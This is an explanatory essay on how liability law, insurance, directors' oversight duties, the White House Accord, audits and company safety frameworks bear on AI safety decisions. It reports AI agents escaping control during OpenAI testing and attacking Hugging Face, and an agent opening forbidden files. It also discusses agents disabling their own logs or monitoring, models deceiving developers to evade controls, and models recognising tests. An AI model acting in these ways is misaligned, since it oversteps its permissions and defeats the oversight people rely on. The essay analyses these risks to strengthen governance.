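KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The victim was a technology company with the skill to investigate, but a hospital whose records system failed might never learn that an AI agent had caused the failure.

Harm is easier to trace to an AI product when the victim used it. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which they say has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. In such cases, a saved conversation can link the product to the harm, although lawyers may still dispute what the conversation caused.

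The developer usually holds the rest of the evidence. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but Bonta says it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Someone harmed in an undisclosed incident might not know whom to sue. An attorney general can demand documents, though Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Fear of liability can make this problem worse, since a company that keeps fewer records of its agents' behaviour is harder to sue. A board that cared only about lawsuits might cut the monitoring its safety team wanted.

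Once victims have traced the harm, they usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and this caused their loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts don't automatically accept an industry's normal practice as reasonable. In 1932, the owners of a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost their case even though most tugboats also lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

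The tugboat case weakens Pusateri's reply as a defence to a negligence claim, though Bonta has not brought one. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a judge decided that better monitoring cost little relative to the danger it prevented, OpenAI could still be found negligent even though its competitors also lacked it.

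Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to some defective products and to activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous even when done carefully. The law is unsettled on whether training or testing an advanced AI model belongs in either group. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, combines claims of negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

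Defendants also have arguments unrelated to care. In another case, according to the plaintiff's article in Scientific American, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the claim because AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president. If a criminal has misused a model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, and courts sometimes accept this, especially if the crime was hard to foresee. Kierans and colleagues would prefer the rule for nuclear plants, whose operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. Until courts or legislators adopt a similar rule, a board could reasonably expect to pay less for misuse of its models than for their malfunctions.

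### What damages leave out

Negligence law mostly compensates people for injuries and damaged property. It often denies compensation to a business that lost money but suffered no physical damage and had no contract with the defendant. In the Skadden memo's scenario, where an AI tool disrupts supply chains far beyond the company that installed it, many of the firms that had to stop work might recover nothing.

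Ordinary damages also cover only the harm an incident caused. Hugging Face's own losses would include the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, but not the harm the same agents could have done to a power company or a hospital. The attack was a near miss in this sense, and ordinary damages give a company little reason to treat a near miss more seriously than any other accident of the same cost.

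Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages when a small accident reveals that the company risked causing a disaster too large for it to pay for. These damages go beyond the victim's loss, and would make the company pay part of the cost of that disaster in advance, while it still exists and a court can collect.

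Suppose, for example, that one kind of failure causes a hundred small accidents for every disaster. A small accident does $10 million of damage, a disaster does $100 billion, and the company could pay only $10 billion of that. Under ordinary law, it would never pay the other $90 billion. If courts divided that amount among the hundred small accidents, the company would owe $900 million in punitive damages for each, on top of the $10 million for the victim. Its incentive to prevent the failure would then reflect the failure's full danger.

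One objection to Weil's plan is that American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and a careful company could still cause a near miss. Weil would change this rule because he wants punitive damages to deter risk-taking that ordinary compensation misses, whether or not anyone behaved badly. State legislators could make that change.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because an ordinary statute can't override it. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and the award in the example is ninety times those damages. The Court has let juries consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have done to the person suing. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred them from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, and Weil's awards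 depend on a danger to millions of such people.

For this calculation, a jury would also have to guess how many disasters occur for every hundred accidents. If the true figure were one disaster per ten thousand accidents, the award in the example should have been $9 million. Weil replies that regulators would have to make similar guesses when they set safety rules, whereas liability puts the pressure on the company, which knows most about its own system. That is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't help a jury choose a number. Weil accepts that his proposal does little about dangers that give no warning, such as a system that behaves well until it can do irreversible damage, and that other kinds of regulation would have to address them.

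California's penalties don't measure the danger either, because they depend on what a judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted a million customers misled by a safety promise, it would be $5 billion. The court orders Bonta wants may matter more, because a judge could require secure testing and monitoring even though Hugging Face suffered little damage. OpenAI would have to comply whether or not the safeguards paid for themselves. After a near miss, such an order comes closer to what the safety team originally asked for than any sum of money does.

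### Companies too small for the harm they cause

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, shows that defendants who cannot pay damages take too little care, as in the earlier worked example. They also have less reason to insure, because a policy would partly pay for losses that their victims would otherwise bear. The effect differs between negligence and strict liability.

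Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause an accident costing $100 billion. A precaution costing $150 million a year would lower the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, which is worth $1 billion a year to the public. Under strict liability the company pays for accidents whether or not it takes the precaution, but it can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth. The precaution therefore saves it only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, so it declines to spend the $150 million.

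If the court instead applies negligence and regards the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if an accident happens. Skipping it would bring a 2% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $200 million a year, so the company pays the $150 million for the precaution. Negligence protects the public better in this example, as long as the court would blame any accident on the missing precaution.

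Under negligence, a judge also has to know which precautions were reasonable. That is feasible for radio receivers on tugboats but much harder for methods of controlling AI agents, which may change between the accident and the trial. Under strict liability, the judge needs to know less because the company has to compare precautions for itself. A company worth less than $7.5 billion would skip the precaution under either rule.

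The number of AI companies in this position depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, considers a $20 billion liability, about the most that one business can insure commercially. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but many AI start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figures date from 2025, when he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic would find it much easier to raise $20 billion at its stock market offering valuation of $1.5 trillion.

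However, share value depends on expected profits and isn't money set aside for victims. A serious accident could destroy those expectations just as the claims arrived, and a company that depended on new capital might then find no investors.

Trout had expected the industry's main problem to be that companies couldn't pay for the harm they caused, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, would act very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. He thinks the race for market share influences them more. This is a guess about two people, but it suggests that liability may be a weak argument even at companies that can pay.

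The combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion, would cover only about a ninth of the damage from the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier worked example.

### Whether the bill arrives in time

A large lawsuit can take years to reach a judgment, and appeals can add more time. By then the executives who approved the test may have left, and the company may have released several more generations of models.

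But the prospect of liability can change behaviour long before anyone pays. In August 2026, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face and well before California sued, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company was then planning to sell shares to the public, and investors who expect a large judgment will pay less for shares. OpenAI also had to consider its customers, its regulators and its engineers' alarm at the attack, so liability doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

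This early pressure depends on people expecting a lawsuit, as they do after an attack. Before a company's first serious accident, a director may see no claim to settle or set money aside for, even if the safety team considers the danger real.

### How insurance turns a risk into a price

An insurer can put a figure on a risk before any accident happens. Suppose it estimates that an agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 million claim. The expected loss is $1 million a year, and the insurer might charge $1.4 million to cover its own expenses and profit. If better monitoring would halve the chance of a claim, the insurer could offer to halve the premium. The safety team can then show the finance director a saving of $700,000 in next year's budget.

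An insurer can also require outside testing, inspect the company's controls, make the company pay the first part of each loss, or refuse a claim if the company broke the agreed rules. Without such conditions, an insured company has less reason to be careful, because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the first section's example of the agent that opened forbidden files, an insurer could have made the repair a condition of cover.

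Insurers don't always use this power. Trout's review of the literature describes insurers that helped write safety codes and paid for research, and others that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Insurers do better when they can observe what a customer does and when losses occur often enough to learn from.

Ordinary business insurance already covers some AI accidents. Professional liability insurance for technology companies may pay if a negligently built agent gives a customer wrong information, and general liability insurance may pay if AI inside a physical product injures someone. Brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen by 2025.

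Few of those policies mention AI. Trout describes insurers' fear of "silent AI", meaning losses that broadly worded policies may cover even though insurers did not price them in. Insurers had unexpected losses of this kind from cyberattacks during the 2010s, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. AI losses can also occur together, because a fault in a popular model, unlike a warehouse fire, could produce claims from thousands of businesses in a week.

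In 2025 more insurers began to write AI exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that insurers might lack the capacity to cover it. An exclusion gives a rich company more reason to prevent accidents, because it has to pay for them itself. But if a start-up is too poor to pay, its victims get no compensation.

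Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. For several years, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than its seller promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, for losses caused by errors in tools such as chatbots. These products suit failures that a customer can notice and measure.

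Insurance leaves a gap for disasters. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. A board can insure against a chatbot's bad advice, but it can't buy a policy against an AI-assisted pandemic, so it has no premium to help it decide how much to spend on preventing one.

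### The nuclear industry's answer

Governments have dealt with uninsurable accidents before. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear operators could owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance. Each operator now buys private cover for its own reactors. If an accident costs more than that cover, every operator in the country has to contribute to a shared second layer. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion.

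*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that laws of this kind also make the operator liable without proof of fault and direct all claims to it, so victims do not have to work out whether a pump manufacturer or a contractor caused the accident. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed a version for AI in which developers of the most capable models would be strictly and solely liable for a defined class of critical accidents, up to a cap, and would have to insure against them.

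A liability cap appears to fail the scale test, since the company would pay nothing extra for harm above it. Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a legal cap well above the company's own resources, combined with compulsory insurance, makes more money available than an unlimited claim against an insolvent company. Japan's experience supports him. Japanese law set no limit on the Fukushima nuclear plant operator's liability after the 2011 disaster, but the government still had to help finance compensation.

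Kierans and colleagues note, however, that limiting the liability does not limit the damage, so the problem of scale remains above the cap.

Nuclear accidents are also easier to define than AI incidents, because a release of radiation has a location and a licensed operator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes about what would count as an insurable "AI incident". Developers might be able to avoid a narrow definition, and an insurer could not price a broad one. Making the developer solely liable could also give other companies less reason to be careful, such as a hospital that gave an agent more access than it needed.

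In his later paper, Trout suggests that a government should require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. He would bar them from using an insurer owned by only one developer. Under a shared insurer, each developer would lose money when another had an accident, and so would want the insurer to inspect its competitors. Trout does not expect such an insurer to form without a legal requirement. He regards existential risks as commercially uninsurable, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would reduce them too.

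### Harms that liability can carry

The liability argument preserves the whole safety concern when a known product injures identifiable people, the law recognises their loss, and the company could pay for it within a few years. An agent that deletes a client's accounts and a medical tool that recommends the wrong dose both fit this description. The expected bill rises with the expected injury, and the victim has both the power and a reason to make the company pay. The company must also have no cheaper way to avoid the bill, such as a contract that moves the loss to its customers or an insurance policy with no conditions.

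The liability argument applies less well to a testing accident that harms outsiders, like the attack on Hugging Face. Such a case has a victim and a solvent company, but the damages depend on what the agents happened to be able to reach. A safety team can use the case to show directors that regulators will sue over a near miss, but it can't use Hugging Face's losses to estimate the cost of the next escape.

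Liability is an even weaker argument for preventing criminal misuse of a model, because the developer can blame the criminal, and for preventing harm spread thinly over millions of people, because few of them would find it worth suing. A company can't lose more than its value, so beyond that point a larger disaster doesn't strengthen the liability argument for precautions. If the safety team's agent might open a client's files today and help disable a power grid next year, a liability estimate can justify a delay to fix the file access, but the team would need another argument for the precautions that only the power grid risk requires.

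## Board oversight: directors' legal duty, internal controls and audits

One such argument rests on the directors' legal duty. Delaware law requires a board to set up a way to hear about serious legal and safety problems, and to take what it hears seriously. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty after the 1996 case that established it. A safety team that relies on it has to show that directors ought to know about the danger and that shareholders could sue them for deliberately not finding out, but not that a precaution pays for itself.

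Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Because the claim belongs to the company, a shareholder must normally first ask the board to sue. Courts excuse this step if too few directors could decide impartially whether to sue, for instance because they would likely have to pay the damages themselves. Many suits fail at this point, before a court examines what the directors did.

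### From Caremark to Blue Bell

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not need to run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch employees breaking the law. That rule changed with a case against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company, as the Delaware Court of Chancery described in *In re Citigroup* (2009). Caremark's shareholders said the directors should have known that employees were breaking a federal law against paying for patient referrals. In his Caremark opinion, William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors could be liable for failing to oversee the company, but only if the failure was "sustained or systematic". He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for winning a judgment.

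The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and held that directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system or controls at all, or if they set up a system and then consciously ignore it. Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court treated this as disloyalty rather than carelessness, which matters because a Delaware company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

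The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering, but the board had approved compliance procedures and received regular reports on them.

The directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had much less evidence of oversight to show. Inspectors repeatedly found problems in its plants from 2009, including condensation dripping into open cartons and a spider's web near the ingredients. Tests found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's minutes for 2014 mention sanitation only once, when an executive reported that an outside audit "went well". In 2015 an outbreak killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

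A shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the minutes and sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside auditors and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) explained that these measures showed only that managers were following standard rules, and that the board itself had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made almost nothing but ice cream, so directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The ruling allowed the suit to proceed and did not decide whether Marchand's allegations were true.

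Like Blue Bell, a developer whose whole business is advanced AI would have little else to sell if customers stopped trusting its products. But the duty only requires directors to make an effort, so they can meet it even if their oversight fails. Strine cites a 2015 suit against General Motors' directors that failed even though defects in the company's cars had killed customers. The board had a system for reporting risk, and the shareholders could argue only that it should have had a better one.

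The duty therefore supports part of the original request from the safety team whose agent opened forbidden files. The board should hear about the fault and ask what managers are doing about it. If the directors discuss it properly and still release the agent on time, they have probably met the duty. The same-action test gives a mixed result, because someone who accepted the oversight argument would want the report but might not want the three-month delay.

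### What the Boeing directors paid

Crashes of Boeing's 737 Max in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Public pension funds from New York and Colorado sued the company's directors, and in September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a Court of Chancery judge, refused to dismiss the case. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an article on oversight of AI that can improve itself, the facts fitted both kinds of breach, because the board had too little safety reporting when it authorised the aircraft and disregarded warnings once the aircraft was flying.

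Two months later the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that announced the deal, calls it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. But OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reported that insurers, rather than the directors, would pay all of it. The insurers paid Boeing, which would keep at least $207.8 million after legal fees of up to $29.7 million (Carrier Management, 2021). That is about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crashes had cost the company, as estimated in Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). The directors did not admit wrongdoing.

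In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to add a director with a background in aviation, engineering or product safety, separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and publish an annual safety report. It would employ an ombudsperson for at least five years to hear concerns from staff doing safety certification work. These terms are closer than the money to what a safety team would ask for, but Boeing agreed to them only after both crashes.

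Even a successful derivative suit recovers only what the company lost, so injuries to outsiders count only if they cost the company money. In the Blue Bell opinion, Strine moved from the three deaths to the shareholders' losses, which he called less consequential "but nonetheless important for this litigation". The oversight duty does no better on the scale test than ordinary liability, and the directors' insurance weakens it further.

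A plaintiff's case also depends on the directors' personal ties. Marchand had to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight Blue Bell directors before he could sue its executives, and the lower court found he had done so for only seven. The eighth, W.J. Rankin, owed his long career at the company to the chief executive's father, and the family had led a fundraising campaign that put Rankin's name on a college building. The Supreme Court decided that these ties were enough to doubt his impartiality. Without them, the claim against the executives would have failed, however bad the company's food safety was.

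### Why ordinary business risk falls outside the duty

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored obvious warnings. They used Caremark's language of reporting systems and red flags. The Court of Chancery dismissed their oversight claims in 2009 because the earlier cases concerned employees who broke the law, while Citigroup had made legal investments that turned out badly.

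The court reasoned that companies earn returns by taking risks, and that after a large loss a judge cannot easily tell whether directors misjudged the odds or judged them correctly and were unlucky. People who know how something ended also tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. The court therefore applied the business judgment rule to such decisions. It didn't quite rule out liability for failing to monitor a business risk, but the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) concluded that such a duty might survive in doctrine while being extraordinarily hard to enforce.

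In 2020, attackers compromised software updates from SolarWinds, a software company, and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. According to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from Harvard University's ethics centre, the Court of Chancery acknowledged that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide services online. But it dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed.

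According to the Harvard essay, a court might still hold directors responsible for a risk that no binding law covers if the company relied heavily on something, the risk was pervasive, and non-binding industry rules indicated a need to act. The SolarWinds judge said this would take an "extreme hypothetical", and the Harvard researchers think some AI risks could qualify. Their reading of the opinion is reasonable, but a director is unlikely to lose a case on it soon.

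Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told investors that misbehaving agents were an operational risk, which is a sensible way to get an investor's attention. But if a company's lawyers describe the danger to the board in the same words, they put it in the category where directors are hardest to sue. The Stanford Law School article makes this point about self-improving AI, and advises company lawyers to present its safety to the board as a compliance and safety obligation rather than a business risk. That description gives directors more reason to worry about their own liability.

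### When a law names the danger

Directors have less discretion over a safety problem when ignoring it would break the law than when it would only hurt the business. Suppose a company's AI agents sometimes disable the logs that record what they do. If the safety team tells the board that this could lose the company customers, the directors can weigh that loss against the cost of a fix, and the business judgment rule protects their decision. If the team instead explains that state law requires the company to report certain incidents, and that nobody would know when one had occurred without the logs, the directors are deciding whether to let the company break the law. Directors of a Delaware corporation may not allow that because it is cheaper.

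California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, makes the second memo possible for the largest developers. The incidents it covers include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Sarah Abrams (2025), writing on a blog about directors' liability, suggested that insurers consider whether the statute raises the risk of claims against the boards of AI companies. The Stanford Law School article argues that the statute gives the oversight duty a firmer basis than an inference about which risks are central to a company. But no court has yet held that the safety of an AI system is mission critical.

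A written warning matters most when it is specific. According to the same article, shareholders would have their best case if lawyers or engineers had told the directors that a particular design would make a system impossible to monitor, and the directors had gone ahead without requiring better controls. For example, the directors might have approved an agent that can change its own code without human review. Executives might respond by keeping such warnings out of writing. This tactic has limits, because a board with no system for receiving warnings also breaches its duty. But a board that gets a bland quarterly summary would be hard to sue.

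In a 2023 case about sexual misconduct at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also have a duty to watch for problems within their areas of responsibility and report serious warnings to the board. A chief technology officer who learned that agents were erasing their logs and told nobody could therefore face the same kind of claim as a director.

However, the argument would weaken if the statute were repealed or narrowed. A board that monitored only the incidents listed in the statute could also miss a danger that legislators had not thought of.

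### The suit against Alphabet's directors

On November 11, 2026, the Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen sued the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and ten other directors and executives. Rijo (2026) summarises the 74-page complaint in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*. Rosen alleges that the defendants let Google build its AI products from pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recordings of people's voices, while telling investors that this was "responsible AI". He also says that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because the market did not know about the legal risk.

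Rosen is asking for damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay, and changes to how the board monitors compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. To show that the directors had warning, he lists copyright suits against Google dating back to 2023 and a $100 million settlement over biometric data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). By the end of November Alphabet had not filed a response, and no court had tested any of the claims.

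The risk in this case is the cost of infringing copyright and collecting voiceprints. None of the claims concerns a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon, so the case doesn't show that shareholders now hold boards responsible for those dangers. Other recent suits are similar. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes a pension fund's suit over violations of privacy law, and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a case against Apple's leaders much like Rosen's.

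Plaintiffs' lawyers have good reasons to sue over copyright and privacy. Statutes prohibit certain conduct, earlier cases put directors on notice, and the company has already paid or may soon have to pay. Someone suing over a catastrophe that has not happened would have no loss to recover and perhaps no broken law to cite.

The Alphabet suit shows one advantage of the oversight duty over shareholder votes, which is that a shareholder can bring a derivative suit without a majority. Rosen's complaint puts the voting power of Alphabet's directors and officers at 54.3%, nearly all of it held by Page and Brin, so outside investors cannot replace the board without their consent. Rosen hasn't said how many shares he owns, but he could bring the same claims with very few.

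### The White House Accord

In a lawsuit, a court examines a board's controls after something has gone wrong. In finance, companies also pay people to examine the controls beforehand, and the US government has now asked AI companies to do the same. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments. These had no dates until the companies met officials in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates they agreed.

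| Commitment | Dates set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
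| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed | "Aim to" hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems on their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Banks have long used a similar arrangement, in which one group runs the controls, a second checks them, and outsiders check both. The main benefit for safety is that, under the Accord, the internal and external auditors report to a board committee, so a manager who wanted to hide a bad result would have to hide it from the auditors too. At Blue Bell, managers received the test results and decided what the directors heard.

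The six signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon, joined the Accord voluntarily, and it created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Each company sets its own minimum standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and still have no findings a year later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the board committees will review "compliance with the Accord", which leaves each company's own directors to judge whether it has complied.

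The Accord may still have legal effects beyond those written into it. Blue Bell lacked a board committee that received regular safety reports, so setting one up protects directors from the claim that they had no system. It also creates a record, so if an outside auditor tells the committee that agents can get around their restrictions and the committee does nothing, a shareholder could argue that the directors consciously ignored a warning. The Citigroup decision would still be an obstacle to that argument unless a law or a central safety obligation were involved. But the Accord could serve as evidence of the industry rules that the Harvard essay mentions.

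### How a financial audit differs

Outside auditors have checked companies' accounts for well over a century, and directors know what to expect from them. An auditor compares the accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write, such as the rules on when a sale counts as revenue. At larger American public companies, the auditor also tests the controls behind the accounts, for example whether one employee can both approve an invoice and pay it.

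A company pays for its own audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient with it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be false. After Enron collapsed, Congress required a committee of independent directors at each listed company to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. It also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

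A company that fails a financial audit may be unable to sell shares to the public and could lose its stock exchange listing, because American securities regulators generally refuse accounts that an auditor has declared unreliable. Lenders may demand their money back. If the auditor finds a serious weakness in the controls, the company has to tell investors even when the accounts are correct. Careless auditors risk lawsuits and penalties.

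An AI safety audit under the Accord is paid for in the same way as a financial audit but is much weaker in every other respect. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they have no agreed standard for how often an agent may break its restrictions before an auditor should object. A bad finding triggers a report to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure that managers fix the problem, but it doesn't stop a release or cut off the company's access to money. The auditor's task is also harder, because it involves judging what a model might do next year rather than checking accounts of the past year, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

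Even a weak audit could be worth having. Companies published audited accounts before governments agreed on detailed standards, and people learned which rules were needed partly from early auditors' disputes with their clients. But directors may treat an audit as a guarantee. Blue Bell's board had an audit that "went well" six months before the company recalled all its products.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

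Until common standards exist, an auditor will mostly have to check a company against its own promises. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and respond to catastrophic risks. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will need once a model has it.

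*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for the AI company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

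Some of the largest gaps were in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. All six signatories of the Accord have agreed to an internal checking team and an outside auditor under its second and third commitments, which address some of these gaps.

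Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company with careful engineers and a short document would score badly. Choosing and weighting the criteria also involves judgement, and the researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management. But the wording of these documents matters to an auditor. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a framework says only that the company may consider a pause, the company complies even if it considers one briefly and carries on. An auditor could then give it a clean report, and the directors could truthfully say that it had followed its policy.

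The company can also change the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Anthropic made the best-known change after their study. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it published a third version, in which it no longer promised to pause regardless of what other developers did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

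Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. That might be true, but any company in a race could use the same argument to drop any burdensome safeguard. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the whole industry. The company's view of its competition changed between the two versions of the policy, but the danger from an uncontrolled model did not shrink, so the original promise failed the stability test much as the Australian climate programmes did.

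Anthropic's revision has some merit, because a promise that a company would not keep is worth little, and regular risk reports give directors and outsiders something to read. But directors can learn of a danger from a report and still not know what to do about it, which a commitment to pause would have settled. An auditor could also have checked whether Anthropic had paused, but would find it much harder to check whether Anthropic weighed its competitors' behaviour correctly.

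### Whether bad news reaches the board

These arrangements all depend on people willing to pass on unwelcome information. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". In the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

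Part of the dispute concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Later that month, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its own AI agents. The three researchers also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

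The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that lets outsiders inspect its most sensitive systems needs rules about what its staff may share, and an employee can break those rules while raising a valid concern. But a rule about sensitive information can be broad enough to cover almost anything an outside evaluator would want to know. OpenAI's directors can find out more than the public can by reading the investigation and interviewing the three researchers without managers present.

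The effect on remaining staff may matter more for the flow of information than whether the dismissals were justified. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI finds that an agent has disabled its own monitoring, and an outside evaluator asks a question that touches on it. Even if the company's account is accurate, the engineer knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator, and may not know exactly where the line was, so it is safest to say less. Ali and co-authors had found that ethics staff at technology companies already saw raising concerns as a personal risk, so it would not take much to make people more cautious.

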